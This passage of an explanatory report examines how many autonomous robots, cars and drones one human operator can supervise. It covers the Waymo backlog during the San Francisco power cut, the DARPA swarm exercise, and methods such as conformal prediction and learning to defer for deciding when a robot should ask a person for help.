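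Keeping up on a bad day would take four operators, so a company that staffs for ordinary days will be short of people. But on an ordinary day, four operators would share 2 requests a minute and be busy 17% of the time, which is expensive and risks inattention from too little work.

The more serious problem is that a common cause can trigger many requests at once. Suppose half of the hundred vehicles meet the same difficulty in the same minute and each sends one request. At 3 requests a minute, the operator would take about 17 minutes to answer all 50. This delay would hardly affect a monthly average. Measuring each vehicle's neglect time separately would not reveal the problem either, because a vehicle tested alone does not compete with others for the operator's attention.

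### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut the power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, ran more than 800 cars in the Bay Area at the time, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. Its cars drive themselves, but a team of people answers questions that the software sends in unusual situations.

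According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that this is the safest choice. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the outage produced a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests, and the backlog delayed some answers. Waymo acknowledges that the delays added to congestion on already overloaded streets. Waymo says it introduced the checks as a precaution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller outages.

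A car waiting for confirmation is like the level 5 robot at the blocked corridor, except that it stops in traffic. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive at 5.46 p.m. that one of its cars was keeping a fire engine from an active fire. The company stopped taking passengers at 6 p.m., told its cars to pull over or return to base, and resumed service the next day.

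The 7,000 crossings show that the cars could usually handle a dark signal, but that figure counts only successes. Waymo's account omits how many requests came in, how many people were answering them and how long the cars waited. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, gives figures from public hearings. Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times that day, and people had to clear about 60 cars from the roads by hand. Emergency dispatchers rang the company 31 times and spent almost three hours on the phone. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

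Some of those 1,600 stops may have been caused by the citywide gridlock, so they do not show how often a request went unanswered. But the dispatchers' calls show that once the cars were stuck, the city's emergency staff also had to wait for someone at Waymo.

### What critics made of the outage

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings of George Mason University, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wanted federal rules on remote operations, including backup staff for catastrophic failures. Both spoke to reporters for Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Their proposals are sensible, but backup staff help only if there are enough of them and they can reach the cars. The calculation above suggests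 that a fleet might need several times its usual staff within minutes.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith offered other explanations, which he labelled as speculation. The outage might have cut the cars' wireless connection, or the cars might have rejected the advice they received. He also suspected that companies in this industry sort and assign requests badly, which can make delays much worse than a shortage of staff would by itself. Of these explanations, the last best fits Waymo's later statement about a backlog, although a shortage of staff would fit it equally well.

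Smith noticed in the pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others. In a traffic jam like this, the order in which the operator answers questions matters a great deal. If car A is blocking car B, an answer to car B is useless until car A has moved, and the operator may have to deal with car B twice. The simple queue leaves this out, so in that model the order has no effect on the average delay if all questions take about equally long. The fan-out formula leaves it out too, because it assumes that one machine's problems don't affect the others.

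He also questioned how the industry describes such cars. On its scale from 0 to 5, a level 4 car must reach a safe state without human help. A car that pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for an answer, when a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3, where the system relies on a person to take over. The argument is partly about definitions, but it also affects supervision, because a long queue only wastes time if cars are safe while they wait, and otherwise every minute in it is dangerous.

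Waymo's main fix was a software update that alerts the cars to regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. The company also promised better emergency plans and more training for fire and police crews. The update reduces the number of requests for confirmation, which is usually cheaper than hiring people who sit idle most of the year. It should work well in the next power cut but would do little in a flood or an earthquake, when the cars would need help with different problems. With fewer checks, the software also makes more decisions at crowded junctions by itself, and Waymo does not say how often the confirmation step had prevented a mistake.

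The two California agencies that license robotaxis, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the Public Utilities Commission, said they were looking into the incident. The DMV was also drafting standards for remote drivers. In November 2026, it ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, but KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) links that order to the cars' encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, so the order is not a finding about the outage. San Francisco has responded by using virtual boundaries to keep robotaxis away from large events. According to GSMinfo, the mayor's office thinks robotaxis work well in normal conditions and fail in unusual ones. Waymo's fleet grew from more than 2,500 cars at the time of the outage to over 4,000.

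### One commander and a hundred robots

The most encouraging evidence for large fleets comes from the US military. DARPA's OFFSET programme paid teams to build swarms that one person could direct in a mock town. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude from the last exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021, that one person can. A commander in a virtual reality headset directed small ground robots and drones, which looked for printed tags that represented enemies, bombs, civilians and clues. Some tags could disable a robot until a "medic" revived it.

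The commander called plays, such as surveying a building or surrounding an area, and software chose suitable vehicles and planned their routes. Drones with low batteries arranged their own replacements. A plan written beforehand launched most of the vehicles at the press of a few buttons. With plays, the fan-out calculation counts interaction time per play instead of per robot. If calling a play takes 1 minute, and the play runs for 4 minutes and uses ten robots, the same formula gives five groups, or fifty robots. On one day, the commander gave a single command meant to send out nearly sixty vehicles.

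The researchers estimated workload every five seconds with Adams's wearable sensors and a noise meter. An estimate of 60 or more out of about 100 counted as overload.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Shifts with recorded estimates | 12 |
| Usable estimates | 12,181 |
| Estimates in overload | 377 (about 3%) |
| Shifts with at least one overload | 8 |
| Longest unbroken overload | 4 minutes 15 seconds |

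The commanders completed their missions, and the overloads were frequent but short. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams says that commanders' workload rose while they prepared a play and dropped sharply once they had issued it. Launching the prepared plan had almost no effect on workload. She adds that neither commander reported reaching a point where they could not continue.

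The worst moments had less to do with the number of robots than with failures that affected many of them at once, as the power cut did in San Francisco. The longest overload came on a day when the radio network kept failing, while the commander was trying to get orders through to only 30 simulated vehicles. Later in the same shift, in gusts of up to 28 miles an hour, one model of drone began to fall out of the sky. The commander's display was not updating at first, and colleagues were asking for all the drones of that model to be recalled.

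The commander's workload also rose whenever they had to manage vehicles individually rather than as a group. When distinguished visitors were watching, the team launched everything at once and many vehicles blocked each other. The commander would normally have let the vehicles sort this out, but stepped in early because of the audience. In the first 35 minutes, 16% of the workload estimates were in overload, compared with 5% for the rest of the shift. On another occasion, a commander had to select simulated drones one by one because the software could not be trusted to exclude real ones, and a mistake could have endangered the safety crew. That commander described feeling "red lined" by such work, which does not fit well with the cheerful summary in the interview.

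### How far the result goes

The two commanders were developers of the system. They had worked on the project for four years and used the interface for three to eight hours a week, so the exercise does not show how well an ordinary rescue worker would do, or someone with as little training as the plant workers at Fukushima.

The "hundred robots" included simulated vehicles. The team had hoped for 250 physical vehicles, but its fleet came to 183, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023). On the main days of the exercise, one commander had between 81 and 93 physical vehicles, and the rest were simulated and never blocked each other. Rain moved four of the twelve recorded shifts into a hotel conference room, with no physical robots. The largest physical launch used 140 vehicles and two commanders. The team recorded the workload of one of them, who never became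 overloaded but reported some of his highest stress. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* gives a figure of up to 250 vehicles at once, which is more than the physical fleet contained.

One person directed the robots, but the mission needed other people to swap batteries, watch for safety, run the software that passed on commands and walk through the launch area to revive drones. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team's system, which was also meant to let a single operator command more than 150 vehicles, so the idea is not specific to one design.

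The workload estimates are weakest for visual workload, which matters most because following a hundred vehicles is mainly visual work. The headset had no room for an eye tracker, so the team used an average value from a model of a different job, supervising one simulated aircraft. That part of the score would not have risen when a commander had too much to look at. The noise meter also broke down on every shift. Stress, however, seems to have raised the estimates of physical effort, so the 3% figure could be too low or too high. The commanders' own workload ratings averaged 33 out of 100, lower than the sensors' average of 47.

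The mock town was also easier to understand than a real disaster. The commander had a three-dimensional model of it with named buildings and floor plans, and the drones could recognise the tags easily, so nobody had to check many false alerts. The town was dynamic, with robots breaking down and enemies appearing, but it was only partly unknown. The exercise does establish that a skilled person can steer a swarm through plays when the machines recover from most of their own problems, which was not obvious beforehand. It doesn't follow that a single operator could take a hundred robots into a collapsed city block. Fleet size also changes during a mission, and Hunt and colleagues found with small swarms that an operator's recent workload can affect how heavy the current workload feels.

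### One crew, many aircraft

Civil aviation authorities do not yet routinely accept such ratios. In the same interview, Adams explains that her exercises took place in military airspace. In ordinary US airspace, one person needs specific approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to monitor several drones. Delivery companies would like one person to be responsible for a hundred or more, and she regards her data as a first step towards making the case for this.

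A NASA-sponsored group is working on the evidence that regulators would need. Military Aerospace's *NASA Ames meeting to shape framework for routine autonomous multi-aircraft operations* (2026) describes the group's attempt to find the smallest number of people, m, who can safely oversee a growing number of aircraft, N. One subgroup simulates large fleets to work out how often people must intervene, so that companies can check the safety of their operations before applying to the FAA. Others are studying how remote crews divide tasks and hand aircraft to each other, and where the rules on flying beyond the operator's sight have gaps. The group has so far produced technical advice and has no power to set a limit.

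A crew sharing one queue of requests can respond faster than the same number of operators working separately, even though the ratio of aircraft to people is the same. Suppose two operators each look after their own hundred aircraft under the earlier conditions, with each operator receiving 2 requests a minute and able to answer 3. The average delay is one minute. If they share a single queue for all two hundred aircraft, either can help when the other is busy, and the delay falls to about 36 seconds. However, an operator who takes a request from an unfamiliar aircraft must first find out what it was doing. Sharing also helps only when the requests are independent. In a storm that affects every aircraft, both operators have a backlog and neither can help the other.

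Drones have less time to wait than cars do. The batteries in Adams's exercise lasted 10 to 20 minutes, so a drone in the overloaded queue, with its 23-minute delay, would have to land before anyone responded. The number of aircraft a crew may supervise therefore depends on what each one does safely without help, as well as on how often it needs help. The US Army has told the NASA group that it is difficult to manage several systems under jamming, which can cut off a whole fleet at once. Simulations in which each aircraft fails separately would miss this, and crew sizes based on them would probably be too small.

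ASTM International, a standards body, is developing a standard that would describe how autonomy changes the human operator's role, instead of using rigid levels of automation. This suits the problem better than a fixed ratio of operators to machines, because a crew that comfortably supervises its aircraft in calm weather can be overwhelmed by the same aircraft an hour later.

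## When should a machine ask a person for help?

The length of an operator's queue depends partly on how readily each machine asks for help. A search robot that asks about every doubtful corridor uses up the operator's time, but one that never asks will sometimes spend ten minutes in the wrong stairwell. To compare asking with not asking, let p be the probability that the machine chooses wrongly on its own, and q the probability that a person answering its question chooses wrongly. Let C be the loss from a mistake and c the loss from asking, which includes the operator's attention and the time the machine spends waiting.

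If the machine acts alone, the expected loss is p × C. If it asks, the expected loss is q × C from the person's mistakes, plus c for the question. Asking therefore pays when

p > q + c ÷ C

Suppose a wrong stairwell costs 10 minutes and the operator picks wrongly one time in ten.

| Operator and mistake | q | c | C | Ask if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried operator | 0.1 | 1.5 min | 10 min | 0.25 |
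| Busy operator | 0.1 | 4 min | 10 min | 0.50 |
| Busy and tired operator | 0.25 | 4 min | 10 min | 0.65 |
| Busy operator, costlier mistake | 0.1 | 4 min | 40 min | 0.20 |

A robot with a 40% chance of choosing wrongly should ask the operator when the operator is not busy, because asking delays it by 2.5 minutes on average and acting alone delays it by 4. When the operator is busy, asking delays it by 5 minutes, so it should act alone unless a mistake could strand it for 40 minutes.

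The rule gives a minute of the operator's time the same weight as a minute of the robot's, which undervalues the operator's time when three robots depend on it. The cost c can also jump for a whole fleet at once, as it did during the Waymo request backlog.

### When the machine misjudges its own chances

The rule works only if the machine's estimate of p is roughly right, and software can be overconfident in unfamiliar places. Suppose dust raises the true chance of a wrong turn to 0.6, but the robot still estimates 0.1. It doesn't ask the unhurried operator and loses 6 minutes on average instead of 2.5. The opposite error wastes less time. A robot that estimates 0.4 when the true chance is 0.1 asks a needless question and loses 2.5 minutes instead of 1.

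With the unhurried operator, asking unnecessarily wastes at most 2.5 minutes, while failing to ask when help is needed can waste up to 7.5. A robot with unreliable estimates should therefore lean towards asking. With the busy operator, both limits are 5 minutes, so unreliable estimates are no longer a reason to favour asking.

Lowering the threshold everywhere has the same drawback as using a more sensitive detector, so a better remedy is to check the machine's confidence against cases with known answers.

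### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for deciding when a machine should ask a person for help. The machine keeps every option it cannot rule out and asks if more than one remains. In an invented example, a robot at a fork scores each possible route, and the scores add up to 1.

1. The team collects past forks for which it knows the right route. Here there are nine.
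2. For each fork, the team notes the score that the robot gave to the right route. From highest to lowest, these are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10.
3. The team decides how often the right route must be among those the robot keeps, say 80% of the time. It multiplies this by the number of cases plus one, which gives 0.8 × 10 = 8, and rounds up if necessary. The eighth score on the list, 0.30, becomes the cut-off.
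4. At a new fork, the robot keeps every route that scores at least 0.30. If exactly one is left, it takes that route, and otherwise it asks.

| Scores at a new fork | 80% target (cut-off 0.30) | 90% target (cut-off 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| Left 0.55, right 0.39, back 0.06 | Keeps two routes and asks | Keeps two routes and asks |
| Left 0.82, right 0.12, back 0.06 | Keeps one route and goes left | Keeps two routes and asks |

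With a stricter target, the robot asks for help more often. Nine cases are too few for a 95% target, which would require a tenth score, so the robot would have to keep every route and ask every time.

The method works because the score of the new fork's right route is equally likely to hold any rank among all ten right-route scores, provided the new fork comes from the same source as the nine old ones. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the top eight, which puts it at or above the cut-off. This holds even if the robot's scores are poor, but the robot then keeps more routes and asks for help more often.

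Conformal prediction's guarantee is an average over all cases. If four-fifths of the forks are clear and one-fifth are dusty, a robot that includes the right route among its options 95% of the time at clear forks and 20% of the time at dusty ones still meets an 80% target. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) makes the same point about diseases, finding no guarantee for individual subsets of classes.

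### What a new environment does to the guarantee

The ranking argument assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases. It no longer applies if the nine forks came from a tidy office and the robot is now in a collapsed basement. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) reports that conformal prediction missed its 90% target in nearly all cases because the new data did not match the calibration data. A more cautious version tolerates a limited change in the data, but the change exceeded that limit even in data the researchers had meant to be familiar.

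The medical imaging paper recommends recalibrating on cases from the new place, but this can take hours. Labelling 400 calibration examples for a household robot took about 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and about 4 hours for multi-step tasks. A rescue team with 30 minutes would have to collect cases at similar sites beforehand.

Software can also detect the change. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a running statistic that grows as new cases stop resembling the old ones. This would help on a long mission, but a robot that meets only a few forks may finish before the statistic has grown enough to show a change convincingly.

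### Language models that ask

Some robots use a large language model to turn a person's instructions into a plan. These models can produce plans that are confident but wrong, and people's instructions are often ambiguous. For example, "Place the bowl in the microwave" is dangerous if there are two bowls and one is metal. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply conformal prediction to this kind of planning, in a system called KnowNo.

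The language model proposes four next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds E for "an option not listed here". Each option's score is the probability the model assigns to its letter. Scoring letters instead of full sentences avoids a bias, because a model tends to assign lower probabilities to longer sentences regardless of merit. Conformal prediction then removes the unlikely options, and if more than one is left, the robot asks the person to choose.

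Plans with several steps need an adjustment because each action changes what the robot meets next, so the steps are not independent cases. Ren and colleagues therefore treated each whole task as one case and scored it by its weakest step.

KnowNo was tested on two real robots. An arm sorted toy food on a table according to a simulated person's preferences, and a wheeled robot handled objects in an office kitchen.

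| | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help | Completed with no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps | 38% |
| Kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks | 51% |

Help roughly doubled the success rate in the first test. But the robot asked at least one question in 92% of the sorting tasks, which would heavily burden someone supervising several robots. A simpler method, which adds up the model's raw scores until they pass a chosen total, did about as well on both tasks but asked for help more often, on 72% of steps and 81% of kitchen tasks.

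The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out whatever plan it picks. In the kitchen test, the plan was right 87% of the time, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly, so q is zero. With an operator who is wrong one time in ten, the true success rate would be lower than the target.

### The successors

Later systems are designed to ask for help less often or to ask for the right kind of help. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac, 2024) had the language model reflect on its uncertainty before planning, and reported fewer unnecessary questions for the same guarantee. *LBAP* (2024) added a check on whether an action is feasible, to make the model's confidence better match the robot's chance of success.

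Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, changed the training of the model itself. Their method penalises the model when it keeps a wrong action alongside the right one. In a simulated grid world, where an agent had to fetch and place coloured objects, the small model they started with needed help at every step. After training, the result depended on the target:

| Target | Missions with a correct plan | Steps with a request for help |
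|---|---|---|
| 85% | 97% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 97.6% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 98.7% | 9.7% |
| 96% | 99% | 13.3% |

Raising the target from the lowest to the highest produced 13 times as many help requests but added only two percentage points of success. An operator with three robots would probably choose the lowest target. Ordinary training without the penalty led to requests for help on 12.7% of steps at the 95% target.

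The researchers also tested the trained model on 80 missions in a different grid world, without recalibrating. The planner asked for help on 6% of steps, and 98.1% of its plans were correct, so it still met the guaranteed success rate even though the guarantee's assumption no longer held. This is encouraging, but the new world was smaller and had the same four types of mission, a much milder change than moving from an office to a ruin.

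*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out its plan. The system samples ten possible movements, predicts the result of each and has a language model describe the results. A second step picks the results that match the instruction, with "none of the above" as an option. If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take control and learns from the correction.

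It is useful to separate questions from requests to steer, because an operator can answer a question in a sentence but has to stop everything else to steer. When Yuan and colleagues had a real robot arm place a cup in one of two bins, their system reached its 85% target when the instructions were clear. People steered for about 6% of each run, compared with 10% when they chose when to step in. On a harder insertion task, the figures were 5% and 6%. However, Yuan and colleagues counted each spoken question as a single time step, which probably makes the burden look lighter than it was. Their rate also can't be compared with KnowNo's, which counts how many steps involved a question.

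One comparison model reasoned step by step before giving its confidence. It classified almost everything as ambiguous, and with some methods it asked for help nearly every time. More reasoning does not automatically produce better judgement about when to ask.

Results are mixed for models that produce movements directly from images. *INSIGHT* (2025) found conformal prediction useful mainly as a baseline, and got its most reliable results from a program trained on detailed labels of when the robot needed help. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a system that met its target success rate in 11 of 12 settings and missed the other by about one percentage point. The system asked for help most often on the longest and hardest set of tasks. When the same number of requests were made at random times, the success rate was 6.5 percentage points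 lower on average, so the timing of requests matters as well as their number.

### Learning to defer

In all of these systems, the robot asks because it is unsure, but a person may do no better on the same case. A method called learning to defer trains the machine to predict when the person is more likely to be right. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, trace the idea to 1957 work on classifiers that could decline to answer. In 2018 other researchers began to model what happens after the machine declines, and in 2020 Mozannar and Sontag found a sound way to train the classifier together with the rule for when it declines.

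The training data contain the right answer and a person's answer for each case. The machine learns its usual labels plus an extra one, "defer", and training rewards that label whenever the person was right. The best policy is to defer when the person is at least as likely as the machine to be right (p ≥ q), so the basic version includes no penalty for asking.

Suppose a detector is wrong about 30% of pale shapes in dim light. A robot that asks for help whenever it is unsure would send them all to the operator. If the operator, looking at a small screen, is wrong about 35% of them, a system that has learned when to defer would classify them itself. But such a system needs many recorded answers from people in similar conditions, which few rescue teams have.

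The basic version also assumes that a person's accuracy never changes. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Their system accounts for whether the person's most recent checked answer was right, and it was more accurate than ordinary learning to defer. However, it receives a person's answers only for the cases it defers, so if it stops deferring to a tired operator, it cannot detect when the operator has recovered.

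In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) count how many cases the person has handled and assume that the person's accuracy first rises and then falls. In one example curve, it starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and declines towards 70%. With the unhurried operator's c and C, that decline would raise the asking threshold from 0.15 to 0.45. The system also keeps the person's share of cases between two limits. Both teams tested their systems only on simulated people, although Mou and colleagues took some of their accuracy curves from real annotators.

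### Does any method consider how busy the operator is?

Most of these methods ignore the operator's current workload. Conformal prediction contains neither c nor C, so a machine using it asks the same question whether the operator is idle or overloaded. Counting past cases measures tiredness from answering questions, but it would treat an operator who has spent 20 minutes freeing a stuck robot as fresh. *PACT* (2026), which concerns household robots, includes methods that work within a daily budget of questions, but a daily budget doesn't account for how busy the operator is at a given moment.

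*To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that feeds people and can ask for help with unfamiliar food. The robot uses the type and timing of its questions to predict how much workload a question will cause, and it adjusts for users with limited mobility, who find questions more demanding. It does not measure what the person is doing at that moment. *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (2018) describes a robot designed to estimate from its own observations when it could interrupt someone. This method comes nearest of these to using current workload, though the people were doing construction tasks, not supervising the robot.

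A team could combine the ideas by preparing two conformal cut-offs and using the looser one while sensors show that the operator is busy. In the example above, lowering the target from 90% to 80% removes the question at the second fork. But busy moments are often difficult, and a guarantee that holds on average may not hold during them.

### Tests with real people

Very few of these results come from operators who had other work to do. The best evidence on such operators is from *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*. Twenty people, mostly novices, each supervised a four-legged Spot robot for three 10-minute sessions while also checking objects it had detected. In one session, the robot sent no alerts. In another, it sent an alert if it barely moved for 12 seconds or found no new ground for 10 seconds. In the third, a learned policy sent alerts when the robot seemed unlikely to recover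 alone and a person seemed likely to help.

| Average per session | No alerts | Simple rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | none | 47% | 63% |
| Workload (Task Load Index) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned policy did best on all four measures, and the differences were statistically significant, though only narrowly for the two alert measures. More than a third of its alerts still led to no useful help. People did not trust the robot more when it used this policy, or rate its alerts as more useful.

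Workload was highest when the robot never asked for help. Participants explained that alerts saved them from watching the robot constantly while they checked objects. This complicates the asking rule, which counts every question as a burden. An operator who can rely on a machine to ask when it needs help can stop monitoring it, which may save more effort than the questions take.

In earlier tests with simulated users, who responded to every alert immediately, the policy cut the time to recover after an alert by about 59% compared with the simple rule. With real people, the time fell from 14.0 to 11.0 seconds, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.056). Such simulations may therefore exaggerate how much well-timed questions help.

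The policy did not measure the participants' workload, and each person had only one robot. The researchers leave teams of several robots to future work.

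## When does human judgement improve on the machine's?

A robot gains from asking a person for help only if the person decides better than the robot would have alone. Robinson and colleagues tested this with the robots CSIRO built for the Subterranean Challenge. They began with the records of four hour-long runs in natural caves in Queensland, where operators steered robots by hand for less than nine minutes in total. The robots detected 14 of the 16 objects that the team correctly reported, and an operator found the other two by studying the map. People did so little that the researchers thought the robots might manage without them.

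### Twelve missions with and without direction

For the controlled test, the researchers built a course of tunnels, ramps, stairs, narrow gaps and dead ends at a CSIRO site in Brisbane, and changed it on each of three days. They hid 16 objects in each version, including ropes, helmets, drills and a mannequin. Two tracked robots and one four-legged Spot searched the course in 30-minute missions, and a second Spot joined them in two of the missions.

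Two operators took part, each with about 100 previous runs on the system. On each course, each operator first ran a mission in which they could intervene as they liked, by marking priority areas, sending a robot to a particular point or steering it by hand. They then ran a second mission on the same course, in which the robots searched by themselves. The operator started the robots and confirmed the objects they reported, but could not direct them or correct a wrong label or position. This produced six pairs of missions.

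| Six missions of each kind | With direction | Without direction |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Distance driven | 9,455 m | 8,324 m |
| Safety events | 2 | 3 |
| Average time to the first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average time from detection to the operator's first look | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from first look to report | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |

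The directed teams found nine more objects and covered about 11% more ground. The difference in safety events is too small to mean much. In the directed missions, one robot fell into a ditch and a safety observer stopped another before it could fall from a steep ramp. In the other missions, one robot caught on some equipment, one fell over and one pulled on temporary fencing.

Directed teams made their first find sooner, but after each find their operators took about twice as long to look at it and report it. Some of this delay must come from the operator's extra work, and some may come from the order of the missions, since an operator confirming objects in the second mission had just seen the same objects in the same places. The operators also had no specific instruction to report quickly.

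The operators rated the directed missions significantly higher for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure and effort. One said that watching without being able to help was less stressful, because he did not have to worry about making bad decisions, but more frustrating.

### One bad run accounts for most of the gap

The totals hide a large difference between the pairs, which appears when we count the finds in the published list for each mission.

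| Course and operator | Found with direction | Found without |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first operator | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second operator | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first operator | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second operator | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first operator | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second operator | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 90 | 79 |

The undirected finds add up to 79, not 81. The two extra are probably objects that an operator reported about a minute after one of the missions ended.

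Four of the six pairs are tied or differ by one object, which supports the researchers' conclusion that robots did about as well alone in routine conditions. On course 3, the second operator's robots found their sixteenth object almost four minutes sooner without direction. Most of the gap comes from the first operator's pair on course 2, where a new obstacle had left only a narrow way through to part of the course, and the robots could not easily get past it without direction. One robot squeezed through a tight spot but then stopped because the software gave it no further task. The operator thought "it just needed an operator to teleop it past the chair", or perhaps a couple of points to drive to.

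However, the same kind of team found 14 objects on the same course when the second operator watched without directing it, as many as his directed team had found. The same software can therefore get stuck on one attempt and succeed on another. If we leave out the pair with the bad run, the directed teams found 76 of 80 objects and the undirected teams found 72. On this evidence, an operator is useful mainly in case a run goes badly wrong, and adds little to a run that is going well.

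The operators did most of this with little manual control, steering by hand for about two minutes per mission on average. For about 70% of the mission time, the robots worked under directed autonomy. Operators marked areas that were likely to hold objects, because the software would otherwise search every nearby corner before moving on. They also guided robots through narrow passages and past obstacles, and sometimes took over because a person could drive faster than the planner would.

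### How far the test can be trusted

The experiment's two operators, with 100 runs each, cannot represent rescue workers who rarely use the system, and both already knew the test site. The directed mission always came first, which could have helped the undirected missions a little because the operators knew what they were looking for when they confirmed the finds.

The missions without direction still depended on people. A person confirmed every find because the detectors gave false alarms. The researchers placed the radio relays on the course beforehand because the robots could not decide where to drop them, and a safety observer followed each robot. The test therefore compares an operator who directs the robots and checks their finds with one who only checks the finds. It does not show how the robots would do with nobody watching.

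The rule against correcting wrong labels and positions has the opposite effect. Some of the gain may come from better checking rather than better directions to the robots. In one directed mission, an operator found an object by clicking around a slightly misplaced detection, and believed the team could not have scored it without him.

### Takeovers that made things worse

Operators can also cause the failures they are trying to prevent. One CSIRO operator described a separate cave run in which he and a colleague lacked confidence in the software, took manual control and "caused the robots to roll over and damage hardware". Robinson and colleagues also cite earlier work, including Murphy's, which found that human operators contribute to more than half of robot failures.

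After one undirected mission, an operator said he would probably have done more damage if he had taken over from the software that steered robots through a door. In his own mission on the same course, he had taken over at that door because the robot was wasting time.

Steering by hand also takes the operator away from the other robots. One operator said, "as soon as you have to grab the joystick, you can't do anything else". If two robots needed help at opposite ends of the course, he would have to choose between them. He said he usually gave priority to a robot he could free in ten seconds and return to autonomy.

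Operators did not always base the decision to intervene on what the robots were doing. One admitted to "panic" when time was short. Another said he had wanted to step in more often than the day before, either because the course was harder or because he was in a worse mood after trouble with the robots. He said this after the directed mission on course 2, which had the largest advantage over its paired undirected mission. We cannot tell whether he was lucky or the course needed him, but reasons like his would not reliably lead an operator to step in at the right moments.

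Watching the robots work alone changed the operators' views. One had expected the robots to run out of time on the paths they chose, but saw them cover the area quickly. He concluded that operators should leave the robots alone unless there was a clear reason to step in. He also suggested that new operators start by watching undirected runs, which is one way to build calibrated trust. His conclusion could be wrong on a harder course, because the robots had not met every kind of obstacle.

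### Ten minutes in the fog

In the 2021 final of the Subterranean Challenge, a human takeover seems to have brought a large gain. Biggie and colleagues report that their team's supervisor drove a Spot robot by hand into a foggy section of tunnel because the robot could not plan a way through the fog. The drive started 22 minutes into the hour-long run and lasted almost ten minutes. Once back in control, the robot explored several new areas and reported six objects, which earned a third of the team's 18 points.

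A table in the same paper credits the fog drive with only two points and an earlier drive into a narrow cave corridor with six. The text twice credits the fog drive with six, which fits the timing better because the team scored five objects in the seven minutes after that drive ended.

The drive's net gain was still probably less than six points. When the supervisor took over, in what appears to be the same drive, the robot had been planning to explore another part of the course that no robot had seen, and it might have found objects there. Nobody ran the same hour without the intervention, so the net gain could be anywhere from one or two points to all six.

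The supervisor could spend ten minutes on one robot only because the others needed no attention. Across the hour, the supervisor made five such interventions, which took 18 minutes in all:

| Purpose | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enter a narrow cave corridor | 4 min | Two objects |
| Pass through fog | 10 min | Six objects |
| Keep a robot away from the course exit | 24 s | A precaution, no objects |
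| Walk a robot down a set of stairs | 3 min 20 s | Failed because the radio link kept dropping |
| Keep another robot away from the course exit | 21 s | A precaution, no objects |

The robot could not plan a route down the stairs by itself because its laser scanner could not see steeply enough.

The same supervisor also spotted five objects that the detector had missed. During the event, the team noticed that the radio network had spare capacity and started sending one compressed picture a second from the front camera of each Spot. The supervisor found four of the objects by watching these pictures live and one by looking back through old images. Information about three other objects also reached the base station, but the supervisor was too busy to notice them. These five objects earned the team five points, and a less busy supervisor might have earned three more.

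Other teams used people in similar places. Tranzatto and colleagues, whose team won the final, report that the supervisor of a rival team, Coordinated Robotics, drove robots by hand through narrow areas when they did not follow the walls by themselves.

### What the operator knows that the robot does not

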